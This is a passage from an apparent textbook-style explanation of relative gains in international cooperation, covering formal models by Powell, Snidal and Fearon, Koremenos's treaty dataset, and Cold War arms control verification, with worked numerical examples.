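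Suppose ten countries share an atmosphere. Cutting pollution costs a country 3 and is worth 1 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If one cheats, it gets 9 and the others get 6 each. The nine could retaliate by abandoning their own cuts, but this would bring everyone down to 0, so each would give up 6 to punish one offender. The cheat may reasonably doubt that they will. A penalty that falls on the cheat alone, such as a trade restriction, would only need to exceed 2 per round to make cheating unprofitable, provided the others were willing to impose it.

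Cooperation is harder among many countries, but still possible. Lipson, drawing on Russell Hardin's work on collective action, notes that large groups can sustain cooperation if they grow out of smaller, overlapping ones whose members can exclude offenders without losing much themselves. An environmental agreement would be more like a trade agreement if a few countries caused most of the damage and already had other dealings with one another that they could withhold.

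The prospect of a shared disaster doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Jervis points out that when a complete breakdown is worse for each side than being exploited, the game becomes Chicken, in which each tries to make the other give way. His example is Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. A government that cares less about an environmental disaster, or can convincingly pretend to, might likewise leave the others to pay for preventing it.

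Finally, the states must have something left to cooperate over. Secret pollution will rarely leave a neighbour helpless, so it should not produce the military case in which no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. But if secret overfishing wipes out a stock, there are no later catches to share, so the threat to stop cooperating deters no one.

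## The critics: relative gains matter only under certain conditions

Grieco argued that every state minds at least a little when a partner gains more, and he built this concern into states' preferences as k in his formula. In the early 1990s, several political scientists asked where k comes from. They accepted that states sometimes refuse profitable deals because a rival would gain more, but they expected this only under certain conditions and used formal models to identify them.

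### The cost of fighting

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains this with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want the highest profit, and explain their different behavior by the market each firm is in.

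In Powell's model, two states each want only to be as rich as possible, and neither cares how rich the other is. They can trade, but either may also use force, and the state that gained more from earlier trade is more likely to win. Before accepting a deal, each state therefore has to consider whether the other would become strong enough to profit from an attack and, if so, whether it would lose more from that attack than it would gain from the deal.

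In a simplified example, countries A and B again face the 3–5 deal, with 2 each if they refuse it. In a second round, they share 8 more units equally if they stay at peace. If they fight, the winner takes all 8 and each side loses c units to the war. Each country's chance of winning equals its share of what the two earned in the first round.

Without the deal, the countries are equally strong. Attacking would bring either of them 4 − c on average, less than the 4 from peace, so neither attacks and A ends up with 2 + 4 = 6. With the deal, B would win a war five times out of eight. Attacking is then worth 5 − c to B, so B attacks if c is below 1. A would get 3 − c from the war and 6 − c in all, so it does better by refusing the deal. If c is above 1, B keeps the peace, and A signs because it gets 3 + 4 = 7.

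| Cost of war to each side (c) | What attacking is worth to B (peace is worth 4) | A's total if it signs (refusing gives 6) | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 5.75 | Refuses |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 5.25 | Refuses |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 7 | Signs |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | Signs |

A has the same preferences in every row, but someone who inferred them from its decisions using Grieco's formula would give it a k above 0.5 in the first two rows and below 0.5 in the last two. A higher cost of war also leaves A worse off until it is high enough to deter B.

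The result depends on how well wealth converts into fighting strength. Suppose the gap gives B only half the advantage, so that B wins nine wars out of sixteen instead of ten. A now signs the deal no matter how much war costs. B still attacks if c is below 0.5, but A then loses less in the war than it gained from the deal.

B may be able to benefit from its strength without fighting. Powell (1996) argued that the danger of war depends on how far the existing division of benefits differs from the distribution of power. In the example, B would have no reason to attack if A gave up one of its 4 units in the second round. A would end up with 6 units, the same as if it had refused the deal. A government can thus have good reason to worry about relative gains even if it expects no war, because it may have to make concessions to keep the peace.

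### More than two states

Powell's argument concerns two states that can hurt each other. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, also considered larger groups of states. He assumed, as realists do, that states care about relative gains, and found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less as the number of states grows.

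The 3–5 deal illustrates this with Grieco's formula if A now compares itself with the average of all the other states. Every state has 2 without a deal, and states outside the deal stay at 2.

| Number of states | Average of the others after the deal | A's utility from the deal | When A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 − 2k | k above 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 − 0.5k | k above 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Never |
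| 5 | 2.75 | 3 + 0.25k | Never |

A falls 2 units behind B in every row, but it also pulls ahead of every state outside the deal. With five states, a government that cares more about its rank is more willing to sign.

Refusing is also riskier if B can find another partner. Suppose a third state, C, will take A's place on the same terms. If A refuses, it stays at 2 while the others average 4, so its utility is 2 − 2k. Signing gives A a utility of 3 − 0.5k, which is higher at any k.

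Snidal also found that concern about relative gains matters much less if the states' absolute gains do not already put them in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt used earlier, where being exploited is worth 1, a state that cares about the gap values exploiting its partner at 3 + 2k, while mutual cooperation is still worth 4. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when k exceeds 0.5. A smaller k can still make cooperation harder, because it makes being exploited worse and exploiting more attractive. When k is 0.25, a state needs to be 75 percent sure that its partner will cooperate before it does so itself, compared with 50 percent when k is zero.

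Having more states does less to reduce concern about relative gains when the good is public. If A and B clean the air and C breathes it without helping, C gains too. If C also gets 5, as B does, then B and C average 5 and A refuses once k exceeds 0.5, as it would with only two states. The large number of countries in environmental talks therefore can't by itself explain why relative gains should matter less there. A better explanation is still that cleaner air adds little to military power.

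### What Grieco's reply saves

In a joint exchange in 1993, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' arguments instead of confronting them. He found Powell's model constructive but said that it left out other important reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof, meant to show that this concern weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell argued that it is useful to try different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

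The many-states example also assumes that A gives every other state the same weight, which a realist could reject. The United States did not weigh the Soviet Union's gains and Luxembourg's equally. If A is one of three states and gives B nine-tenths of the weight, it refuses once k exceeds about 0.59, close to the two-state figure. Adding a third state therefore makes cooperation only slightly easier for two enemies who mainly compare themselves with each other. Snidal himself allows that relative gains may shape cooperation when a small number of states dominate world politics.

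Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, goes further and argues that the case for relative gains concerns fading as the number of states grows rests on inaccurate assumptions. More states may also create new dangers. In standard models of two states bargaining under the threat of war, there is always some agreement that both prefer to fighting, provided that each knows the other's strength and can trust its promises. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that with three states there may be no such agreement, so war can break out even under those conditions.

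A realist can reply to Powell that the cost of fighting may change. War may be too costly today but much less costly in ten years, and a government that has let its rival pull ahead cannot easily undo that. In the two-round example, suppose c will probably be 3 but might fall to 0.25 before the second round. A then gets either 7 or 5.75 by signing, and it refuses only if it thinks the fall is more than 80 percent likely. A smaller risk would be enough to make A refuse if the second round were worth more than the first. Governments can therefore worry about relative gains even in peacetime, but only if they fear a change that is fairly likely or would be very bad for them.

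Grieco's reply therefore supports the realist claim for serious rivals, and perhaps for states that expect to become rivals soon. It gives much less support to his broader claim that states are always concerned about relative gains, even when dealing with allies. If commercial rivalry is one of the sources of this concern that Powell left out, the concern no longer has much to do with survival, which realists had given as its source.

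### Hard bargaining is a different problem

States can also fail to agree because each wants a larger share. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that almost every attempt at cooperation, whether on arms, trade or the environment, has the same two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. He thought that scholars who asked whether an issue was a prisoner's dilemma or some other simple game had mostly overlooked the bargaining stage.

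His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and each loses something for every year without a deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state can profit from cheating until the other finds out. If they do not settle at once, the average wait for an agreement is:

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

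Here x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future payoffs. A low r means that future payoffs count for more, which is called a long shadow of the future.

In one of Fearon's examples, x − y is 1 and each state loses 5 a year. The average wait is one year if r is 10 percent, two years if it is 5 percent, and ten years if it is 1 percent. A patient state has more to gain from the better deal, which it expects to enjoy for longer, and loses less by waiting for it. Patience also makes cheating less attractive once the states have agreed. If r is halved, an agreement can be enforced even if breaches go unnoticed for twice as long, but the average wait for an agreement also doubles.

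The model is restrictive because it allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually compromise between them. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when such compromises are possible. If each state knows what the other would accept, most models predict an immediate agreement. If they don't know, a state may still hold out to show that it can tolerate delay. Even the two-deal model allows quick agreements, so it predicts only that long stand-offs will sometimes happen.

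Trade talks offer some support. In the Kennedy Round of world trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Having several parties can also speed up talks, because a state that holds out risks exclusion. When Britain was slowing down talks on the Single European Act, which created the European Community's internal market, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area.

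A government holding out for better terms can look to outsiders as if it wants no agreement at all. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the arms race to any agreement they could have reached with Moscow. Fearon reads the same evidence differently. In June 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Dulles seems to have thought an agreement worth having, but expected better terms if he waited.

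Many of the disputes that Grieco took as evidence of relative-gains concerns also look more like hard bargaining. Fearon argues that a true relative-gains problem arises only when states cannot commit not to use their future strength to extract more, and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. He found little evidence that Europeans feared American threats or extortion when they argued over trade codes. A government that worries about the long-run prosperity of its high-technology companies is concerned with absolute gains.

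The second condition is harder to meet. In the two-round example, A and B could split the first 8 units equally. Neither would gain a military edge, and A would get 8 units in total. If they fail because each insists on a larger share, the relative-gains problem depends on a bargaining problem. Fearon reports that Grieco thought it implausible that states would routinely settle such worries by bargaining, since states sometimes do receive unequal gains. But when a signed agreement produces unequal gains, the state that gained less still accepted it. Fearon suggests an exception that better supports Grieco, which is that very cautious states may reject every division if they can't predict who will gain more.

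Past negotiations are also weaker evidence about cheating than they seem. Governments seldom bargain seriously over an agreement they do not expect to be able to enforce, so a study of only serious negotiations will find many quarrels over terms and few worries about cheating. This weakens Grieco's finding that fear of cheating did not explain how well the Tokyo Round codes worked, because governments may have written only the codes they thought they could enforce.

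### Why rivalry alone is not tragic

Realists often describe power politics as tragic because states end up worse off than any of them wanted. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues that anarchy cannot have this effect in a truly zero-sum world. The tragedy requires an outcome that all states would have preferred, and no such outcome exists when one state's gain is always another's loss.

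The strongest version of the relative-gains argument, in which states care only about who is ahead, undermines the complaint that anarchy makes states miss chances to cooperate. Suppose two such countries each spend half their wealth on weapons and remain level. Neither thinks itself worse off, so they have nothing to gain by disarming together. They would regret the waste only if they also wanted the wealth for itself.

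Arming can itself create the conflict. Two countries that want only to be rich have no quarrel over who is richer, but either can use weapons to take a neighbour's wealth or win a dispute with it. Suppose they divide 10 units in proportion to what each spends on arms, and share equally if neither spends anything. If neither arms, each has 5, but if only one does, it can take nearly everything with a tiny army. When each chooses its best response to the other, both spend 2.5 and are left with 2.5, so they still have equal shares but have lost half the total wealth.

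An agreement to spend 1 each would leave both with 4, but either could then raise its spending to about 2.2 and end up with 4.7. Both have an interest in the agreement and a reason to cheat on it, even though neither envies the other. This is closer to Lipson's account of why security cooperation fails than to Grieco's.

### When a gap should stop a deal

Concern for relative gains should therefore prevent agreements mainly between a few serious rivals, when the side that gains more could turn its gain into power and use that power without suffering too much harm itself. These conditions matter in combination, because a large gain in wealth is harmless if it brings no military advantage, and a military advantage is of little use to a country that would be ruined by using it.

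Nuclear rivals therefore support the realists less clearly than they seem to. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other closely and bargained directly over weapons, but war would have done both so much damage that a few extra missiles could hardly have made it worthwhile. Relative gains should matter again if one side can hope for a decisive victory. In the two-round example, if the 3–5 deal made B certain to win, B would attack as long as its losses from the war were less than 4, instead of less than 1. A decisive advantage may also reduce the attacker's losses, because the victim can no longer strike back.

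## What treaty data show about security and environmental agreements

Lipson relied on argument and examples, and Grieco on a few trade codes. With a large sample of treaties, researchers can check more broadly whether security agreements face worse problems than environmental ones.

Lipson himself helped start the research that made such a check possible. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states build institutions to serve their own goals, so the rules should reflect the problems states were trying to solve. In this rational-design approach, the problems include the temptation to cheat, disputes over how to share the gains, large numbers of participants and uncertainty. The rules that vary include who may join, who controls the institution and how easily members can adjust their obligations.

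Realists such as Mearsheimer would expect the rules to reflect power. Koremenos and colleagues think this exaggerates an important point, because institutions are slow to adapt when power shifts. Japan and Germany, for example, have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them without permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

### A random sample of treaties

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew treaties at random, whereas most earlier research on cooperation used cases that scholars had picked to illustrate a theory. Her dataset, the Continent of International Law (COIL), comes from the United Nations Treaty Series, which publishes the agreements that governments register with the UN. The working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) explains that she listed agreements under the UN's subject headings, put each list in random order and removed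 those that did not qualify, mostly agreements between one state and an international organization. Her security group combines the headings "Security" and "Disarmament", so it includes both defence pacts and arms control agreements.

The working paper covers 145 agreements from an online collection that at the time ended in 1986. *What's left out and why?* (Koremenos 2013) uses a later sample of 234 agreements: 103 on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. These totals do not show how often states agree on each subject, because Koremenos sampled each subject separately.

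One team of coders answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's text. A separate team used the agreement's goals and background research on the states' relations to judge which problems the states had faced. This separation matters because a coder who had just read a strict inspection clause might assume that the states feared cheating.

Three of the problems are especially relevant here. *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to Koremenos's later book, defines a serious enforcement problem as one in which at least some members would do better by cheating while others cooperate than by cooperating themselves. Uncertainty about behaviour means states have trouble observing what their partners do. A distribution problem means states prefer different versions of the agreement.

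An agreement can have several problems at once. In 1974, Denmark and Sweden agreed to protect the Sound, the strait between them, from pollution. The coders found an enforcement problem, because towns and factories could save money by treating less waste water. They also found uncertainty about behaviour, because nobody can adequately observe such discharges with the naked eye.

### Similar temptations, different uncertainties

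If security is harder for Lipson's reasons, and the environment resembles trade, one might expect enforcement problems and uncertainty about behaviour to be more common in security agreements. The working paper gives these shares, with the approximate number of agreements in brackets:

| Problem | Economics (71) | Environment (25) | Human rights (24) | Security (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 29% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
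| Uncertainty about behaviour | 1% | 28% | 52% | 8% |
| Distribution | 14% | 24% | 67% | 32% |
| Uncertainty about preferences | 0% | 0% | 37% | 20% |

Enforcement problems are about equally common in security and environmental agreements. The shares, 24 and 20 percent, differ by a single agreement. A later journal article, *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2013), puts the share for all subjects at 30 percent and calls such problems "far from universal".

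Uncertainty about behaviour appears in seven environmental agreements and only two security agreements, contrary to the prediction. The samples are small, and a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven even if the two subjects were alike. Still, behaviour could plausibly be harder to observe on environmental issues. *Information and International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala 2010) cites Ronald Mitchell's contrast between ocean dumping, which a state can easily conceal, and ballistic missile tests, which are obvious.

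Security agreements do differ from environmental ones in uncertainty about preferences, or what a partner really wants. The coders found this problem in five of the 25 security agreements and in none of the environmental ones. One of the five was the 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan. No agreement between the United States and Canada had the problem. This pattern fits the realist worry about intentions better than it fits Lipson's worry about monitoring.

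The figures also don't measure Lipson's other reason, the harm a state suffers when another exploits it. The coding rule covers whether a state could gain by cheating, but not how much its victim would lose. An agreement could count as having an enforcement problem whether the victim would lose some fish or a war. The rule includes the incentives of companies as well as governments, which makes it easier for an environmental agreement to qualify.

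### Does the problem or the subject explain the rules?

Koremenos's main conclusion is that states fit the rules of an agreement to the problems behind it. In her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, she points out that it is hard for a state to know what others are doing under both a ban on chemical weapons and a treaty on women's rights, though the two subjects have little in common. She argues in the opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, that there is "no need for separate theoretical lenses" for different subjects.

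A state can attach a reservation to a treaty to exempt itself from part of it or change how that part applies to it. States had attached reservations to 32 percent of the human rights agreements by the time they took effect, compared with 1 percent of the economic ones. But once Koremenos accounts for the problems and the kinds of states involved, human rights agreements no longer differ from the others in reservations or vagueness.

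If this holds generally, the label "security" or "environment" is a poor guide to what an agreement needs. Negotiators should ask whether members can gain by cheating and whether others would notice. A pollution treaty whose members can hide their breaches may need inspectors as much as an arms treaty does.

Some clauses vary a good deal by subject. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that about half of all agreements include rules for settling disputes, but fewer than a third of environmental agreements do. Just over half of all agreements provide for monitoring. The average agreement lets members withdraw but has no escape clause, which would let them suspend their duties in special circumstances.

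Formal punishment varies most clearly. It appears in 46 percent of economic agreements and 44 percent of human rights agreements, but in only 17 percent of security agreements and 9 percent of environmental ones. Koremenos used a statistical model to separate the effect of the problem from that of the subject. For an agreement among three or more states with no other serious problem, her estimates imply these chances of finding a punishment clause:

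| Subject | Without an enforcement problem | With an enforcement problem |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 46% | 80% |
| Environment | 2% | 12% |
| Human rights | 17% | 50% |
| Security | 14% | 45% |

An enforcement problem makes an agreement more likely to include punishment in every area, as the rational-design approach predicts. But an environmental agreement with an enforcement problem is still slightly less likely to include punishment than a security agreement without one. The subject therefore matters a great deal even when we know whether there is an enforcement problem, although the environmental estimates are rough because only four environmental agreements had a punishment clause.

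One possible reason is that environmental retaliation is hard to aim at the offender alone, so governments may see little point in writing it into a treaty. Environmental agreements do often allow members to take away a violator's rights and privileges, according to research by Chayes and colleagues that Koremenos cites, but members rarely use these penalties. Chayes and colleagues took this as a sign that the penalties don't work, while Koremenos replies that a penalty may go unused because it deters violations.

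A written clause is also an imperfect measure of enforcement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no formal punishment, but Koremenos argues that its members understand that others may respond to a violation. By contrast, the treaty banning biological weapons counts as having formal punishment because a member can complain to the UN Security Council, though this may not help a state whose rival has a veto there. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012), an earlier version of the article, lists the Montreal Protocol among the agreements with no punishment clause and among the few that promise help to members who struggle to comply.

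### Agreements that states never reached

COIL contains only agreements that states reached, which may differ systematically from those that failed. Fearon raised a similar problem about studies of serious negotiations. This selection bias is particularly important for Lipson's argument, because if fear of cheating prevents the most dangerous arms agreements, those agreements will be missing from the data.

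Suppose governments consider 100 proposals for arms agreements and 100 for environmental ones. Enforcement problems affect 80 of the arms proposals and 30 of the environmental ones. In both areas, 60 percent of the proposals without enforcement problems succeed. Of the proposals with enforcement problems, only 5 percent succeed in arms, compared with 40 percent in the environment.

| | Arms | Environment |
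|---|---|---|
| Proposals with an enforcement problem | 80 | 30 |
| Agreements reached despite the problem | 4 | 12 |
| Agreements reached without the problem | 12 | 42 |
| Share of all agreements reached that have the problem | 25% | 22% |

Enforcement problems prevented 44 arms agreements that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 6 environmental ones. Someone who saw only the last row would miss this difference and conclude that cheating is about as serious a problem in both areas. The actual shares of 24 and 20 percent are therefore equally compatible with a very strong version of Lipson's argument and with no difference between the areas.

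Koremenos recognizes the problem. She replies that scholars often want to know how states design the agreements they do reach, which is a fair defence of her project. Her book also has an appendix on selection, which discusses the decades of failed cooperation between the United States and Cuba. But Lipson's claim is about how often states cooperate, so testing it would require a list of proposals that includes the failures. Lipson would be right if arms proposals failed more often than environmental proposals with similar benefits, especially where cheating would seriously harm the victim or be hard to detect. Such a list would be very hard to compile because many ideas never reach negotiations.

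Counting signed agreements may also make environmental cooperation look more successful than it is. If one of two rivals refuses an arms treaty, there is no treaty to count, whereas an environmental treaty among many states can take effect without some of the countries it needs to meet its goals. Peacock and colleagues (2020) note in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* that environmental treaties have grown in number but have struggled to attract and keep enough members to meet their goals. States are tempted to stay out and benefit from what others do.

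The rules of an agreement don't show how much it requires states to change their behavior. Koremenos and Raustiala agree with Downs and colleagues that states often negotiate treaties that largely preserve the status quo. Such a treaty might still have excellent inspectors, even if no state wanted to do what it prohibits. The low rate of punishment in environmental agreements could mean that governments trust one another or that they promised too little to need punishment.

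COIL also gives every agreement equal weight, so a two-page deal on fighting locusts counts as much as a treaty that creates a major organization. Koremenos defends this by arguing that a modest agreement between two poor countries may improve many lives while a famous treaty changes very little. But when security is compared with the environment, many shallow agreements can obscure a few deep ones.

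### Allies and rivals under one heading

Lipson and the realists were mainly concerned with states that might fight each other, but many security agreements are between friendly states. An ally may fail to provide the military help it promised, but its partner does not usually need inspectors to look for hidden missiles. Counting these promises together with arms control agreements could make security agreements look easier to monitor than they are between rivals.

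Under the coding rules, arms control typically has an enforcement problem for at least some of the states involved. Only about a quarter of the security agreements in the working paper have this problem, so most of them probably pose a different kind of problem from the one Lipson had in mind.

Separating disarmament agreements from other security agreements gives his argument more support. Koremenos finds that 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. We would expect this difference if states that limit weapons worry more about secret cheating than states that promise to help each other. The difference could also partly reflect the number of members, because a large group has more reason to share the work of monitoring than two states do.

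Some environmental agreements, like arms control agreements, provide for inspection. Koremenos and Raustiala cite a 1998 study that found that four of the 19 wildlife agreements concluded since 1970 provided for on-site inspection.

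## Arms agreements between Cold War rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union offer a more direct test than a mixed sample of treaties, because each was the other's main enemy and either could have destroyed the other. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the United States alone spent at least $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on its nuclear weapons programme during the Cold War. Yet the two governments agreed to stop some nuclear tests, limit missiles and the defences against them, and eventually destroy whole types of missile.

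### Limits that each side could check from home

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and the British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded compulsory visits as espionage. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. The negotiators got round the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Neither side had to admit inspectors, and both could go on developing warheads without fear of falling behind.

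Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming missiles, so a country with good ones might hope to strike first and survive the retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how hard some American officials tried to gain an advantage over the Soviets. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, believed that American electronics and computing would produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build, and he wanted 12 sites. Congress was reluctant, and in August 1969 the vice president had to break a 50–50 Senate tie over the first two. Laird then came to favour strict limits for both countries, because the Soviets might otherwise build what Congress would not fund.

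In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two missile-defense bases each, and the Soviets accepted the idea of low limits. When it seemed that Congress might fund four bases after all, the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. The American negotiators lowered this to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equality, and the ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two bases, later reduced to one. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had told President Nixon in 1969 that a deal could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". These officials thought about relative gains as much as Grieco would expect, though under his formula states that care about relative gains can still settle for equality.

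The treaty's supporters in the Pentagon still hoped to gain an advantage later. They made sure that the treaty allowed some testing, did not ban research on more advanced defences, and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The United States withdrew in 2002.

SALT I, the companion agreement on offensive missiles, set unequal limits. It froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and allowed them up to 710 and 950 submarine launchers, respectively. The United States could accept lower limits because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles.

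Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with the Freeze, a similar American proposal from 1964 that failed. The Americans had publicly demanded inspections that some of them privately thought too dangerous to accept at home, and the Soviets refused. By the time of SALT I, satellites had become good enough for both sides to do without inspectors. But the balance of weapons could also explain the different outcomes. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, as a footnote in Coe and Vaynman's appendix acknowledges. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up, so a realist would predict both outcomes without considering satellites.

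SALT I also restrained the arms race less than it would appear from the launcher limits alone, because each side could put more warheads on the launchers it kept. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a critical study from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, stresses how much the Soviet Union increased the number and lethality of its warheads after 1972. The United States also added warheads to its permitted launchers.

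### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

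Lipson's worry about monitoring fits this case exactly, but his worry about the harm from being cheated fits less well. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and it still had its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union deceived its partners for well over a decade without gaining the power to dictate terms to them.

Inspections could have made such a deception much harder, but the United States did not want them even after the Soviet programme came to light. Coe and Vaynman quote a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work from foreign inspectors.

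### Enough openness, but not too much

Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections that can prove compliance may also reveal military secrets to a rival. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, state A wants to keep state B from arming. A can attack, build more arms of its own, or offer B a better share of whatever they are disputing if B doesn't arm. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. A deal is "closed" if A relies on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if B admits inspectors.

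Suppose the two states have 100 units to divide over the coming years. Without a deal, they fall into an arms race that wastes 10 units and leaves A with 50 and B with 40. A will not accept less than 50 from a deal, so the most it can offer B is also 50. Each attempt by B to cheat uses up 1 of its units and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a new weapon before A can react. With that weapon, B could insist on 90. A failed attempt starts the arms race if A detects it; otherwise the deal continues.

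Let t be the chance that A detects a failed attempt. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal when:

50 ≥ 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × [40t + 50(1 − t)] − 1

This holds when t, the chance that A detects a failed attempt, is at least 33 percent. This minimum is the transparency requirement, and it would rise to 88 percent if an attempt succeeded one time in five.

If satellites and spies can give A that chance, a closed deal is possible. If they cannot, B has to admit inspectors, who may learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Suppose this knowledge would give A an extra g units in a conflict and leave B with g fewer. A could get 50 + g by turning on B, so it will want at least that much from the deal. B can throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40 − 1 = 44. The deal must leave B at least 44, so the security requirement is that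 g be no more than 6.

| Value to A of what inspectors learn (g) | Chance of detection needed | Most that A can offer B | What B gets by expelling inspectors and arming | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50 | 44 | Possible |
| 3 | 37% | 47 | 44 | Possible |
| 6 | 40% | 44 | 44 | Just possible |
| 10 | 44% | 40 | 44 | Impossible |

More thorough inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also increase what A could gain by exploiting the information they reveal. A deal is possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to deter B from cheating without revealing so much that A would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

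How much inspections reveal depends on the weapon and the country. Checking a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs requires visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to the ban. A country with a free press has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than a closed one. An outside body could also inspect country B and tell country A only whether B was complying, but B would have to trust that body to keep A's spies out.

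Coe and Vaynman conclude from the model that if inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying, the two states could always make a deal, even about a weapon that would give B a decisive advantage. B would be arming anyway without the deal, so A would be no worse off with it. But the model assumes that any single attempt to arm is unlikely to succeed before A can find out. In the example, if attempts succeeded three times in ten, B would cheat even if A was certain to detect every failure. The conclusion therefore does not cover a sudden breach that leaves the victim helpless.

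Coe and Vaynman define a deal as one in which the state that could arm refrains from doing so. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union had no deal on biological weapons, even though they had a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore does not contradict the theory, although governments signed it when nobody could monitor it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty required inspectors because the two countries could not verify the ban by satellite. Crews could move the missiles on mobile launchers, often at night.

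In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. They later realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, including those that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant.

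In the second round, the two sides agreed that each could permanently monitor the gates of only one missile factory. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without opening the canister. The scanner showed whether a missile was banned and very little else. The Soviets still complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

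Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what secrecy protected. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. They had begun to suspect that the army was hiding its incompetence more than its strength. This fits the model, in which a state opens up when it expects inspections to reveal little of military value. But leaders who already wanted a treaty had reason to decide that inspections were harmless, so that wish may have partly shaped their new assessment.

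### Iraq and the years between the wars

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in two other settings. These and the superpower case together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection could have saved.

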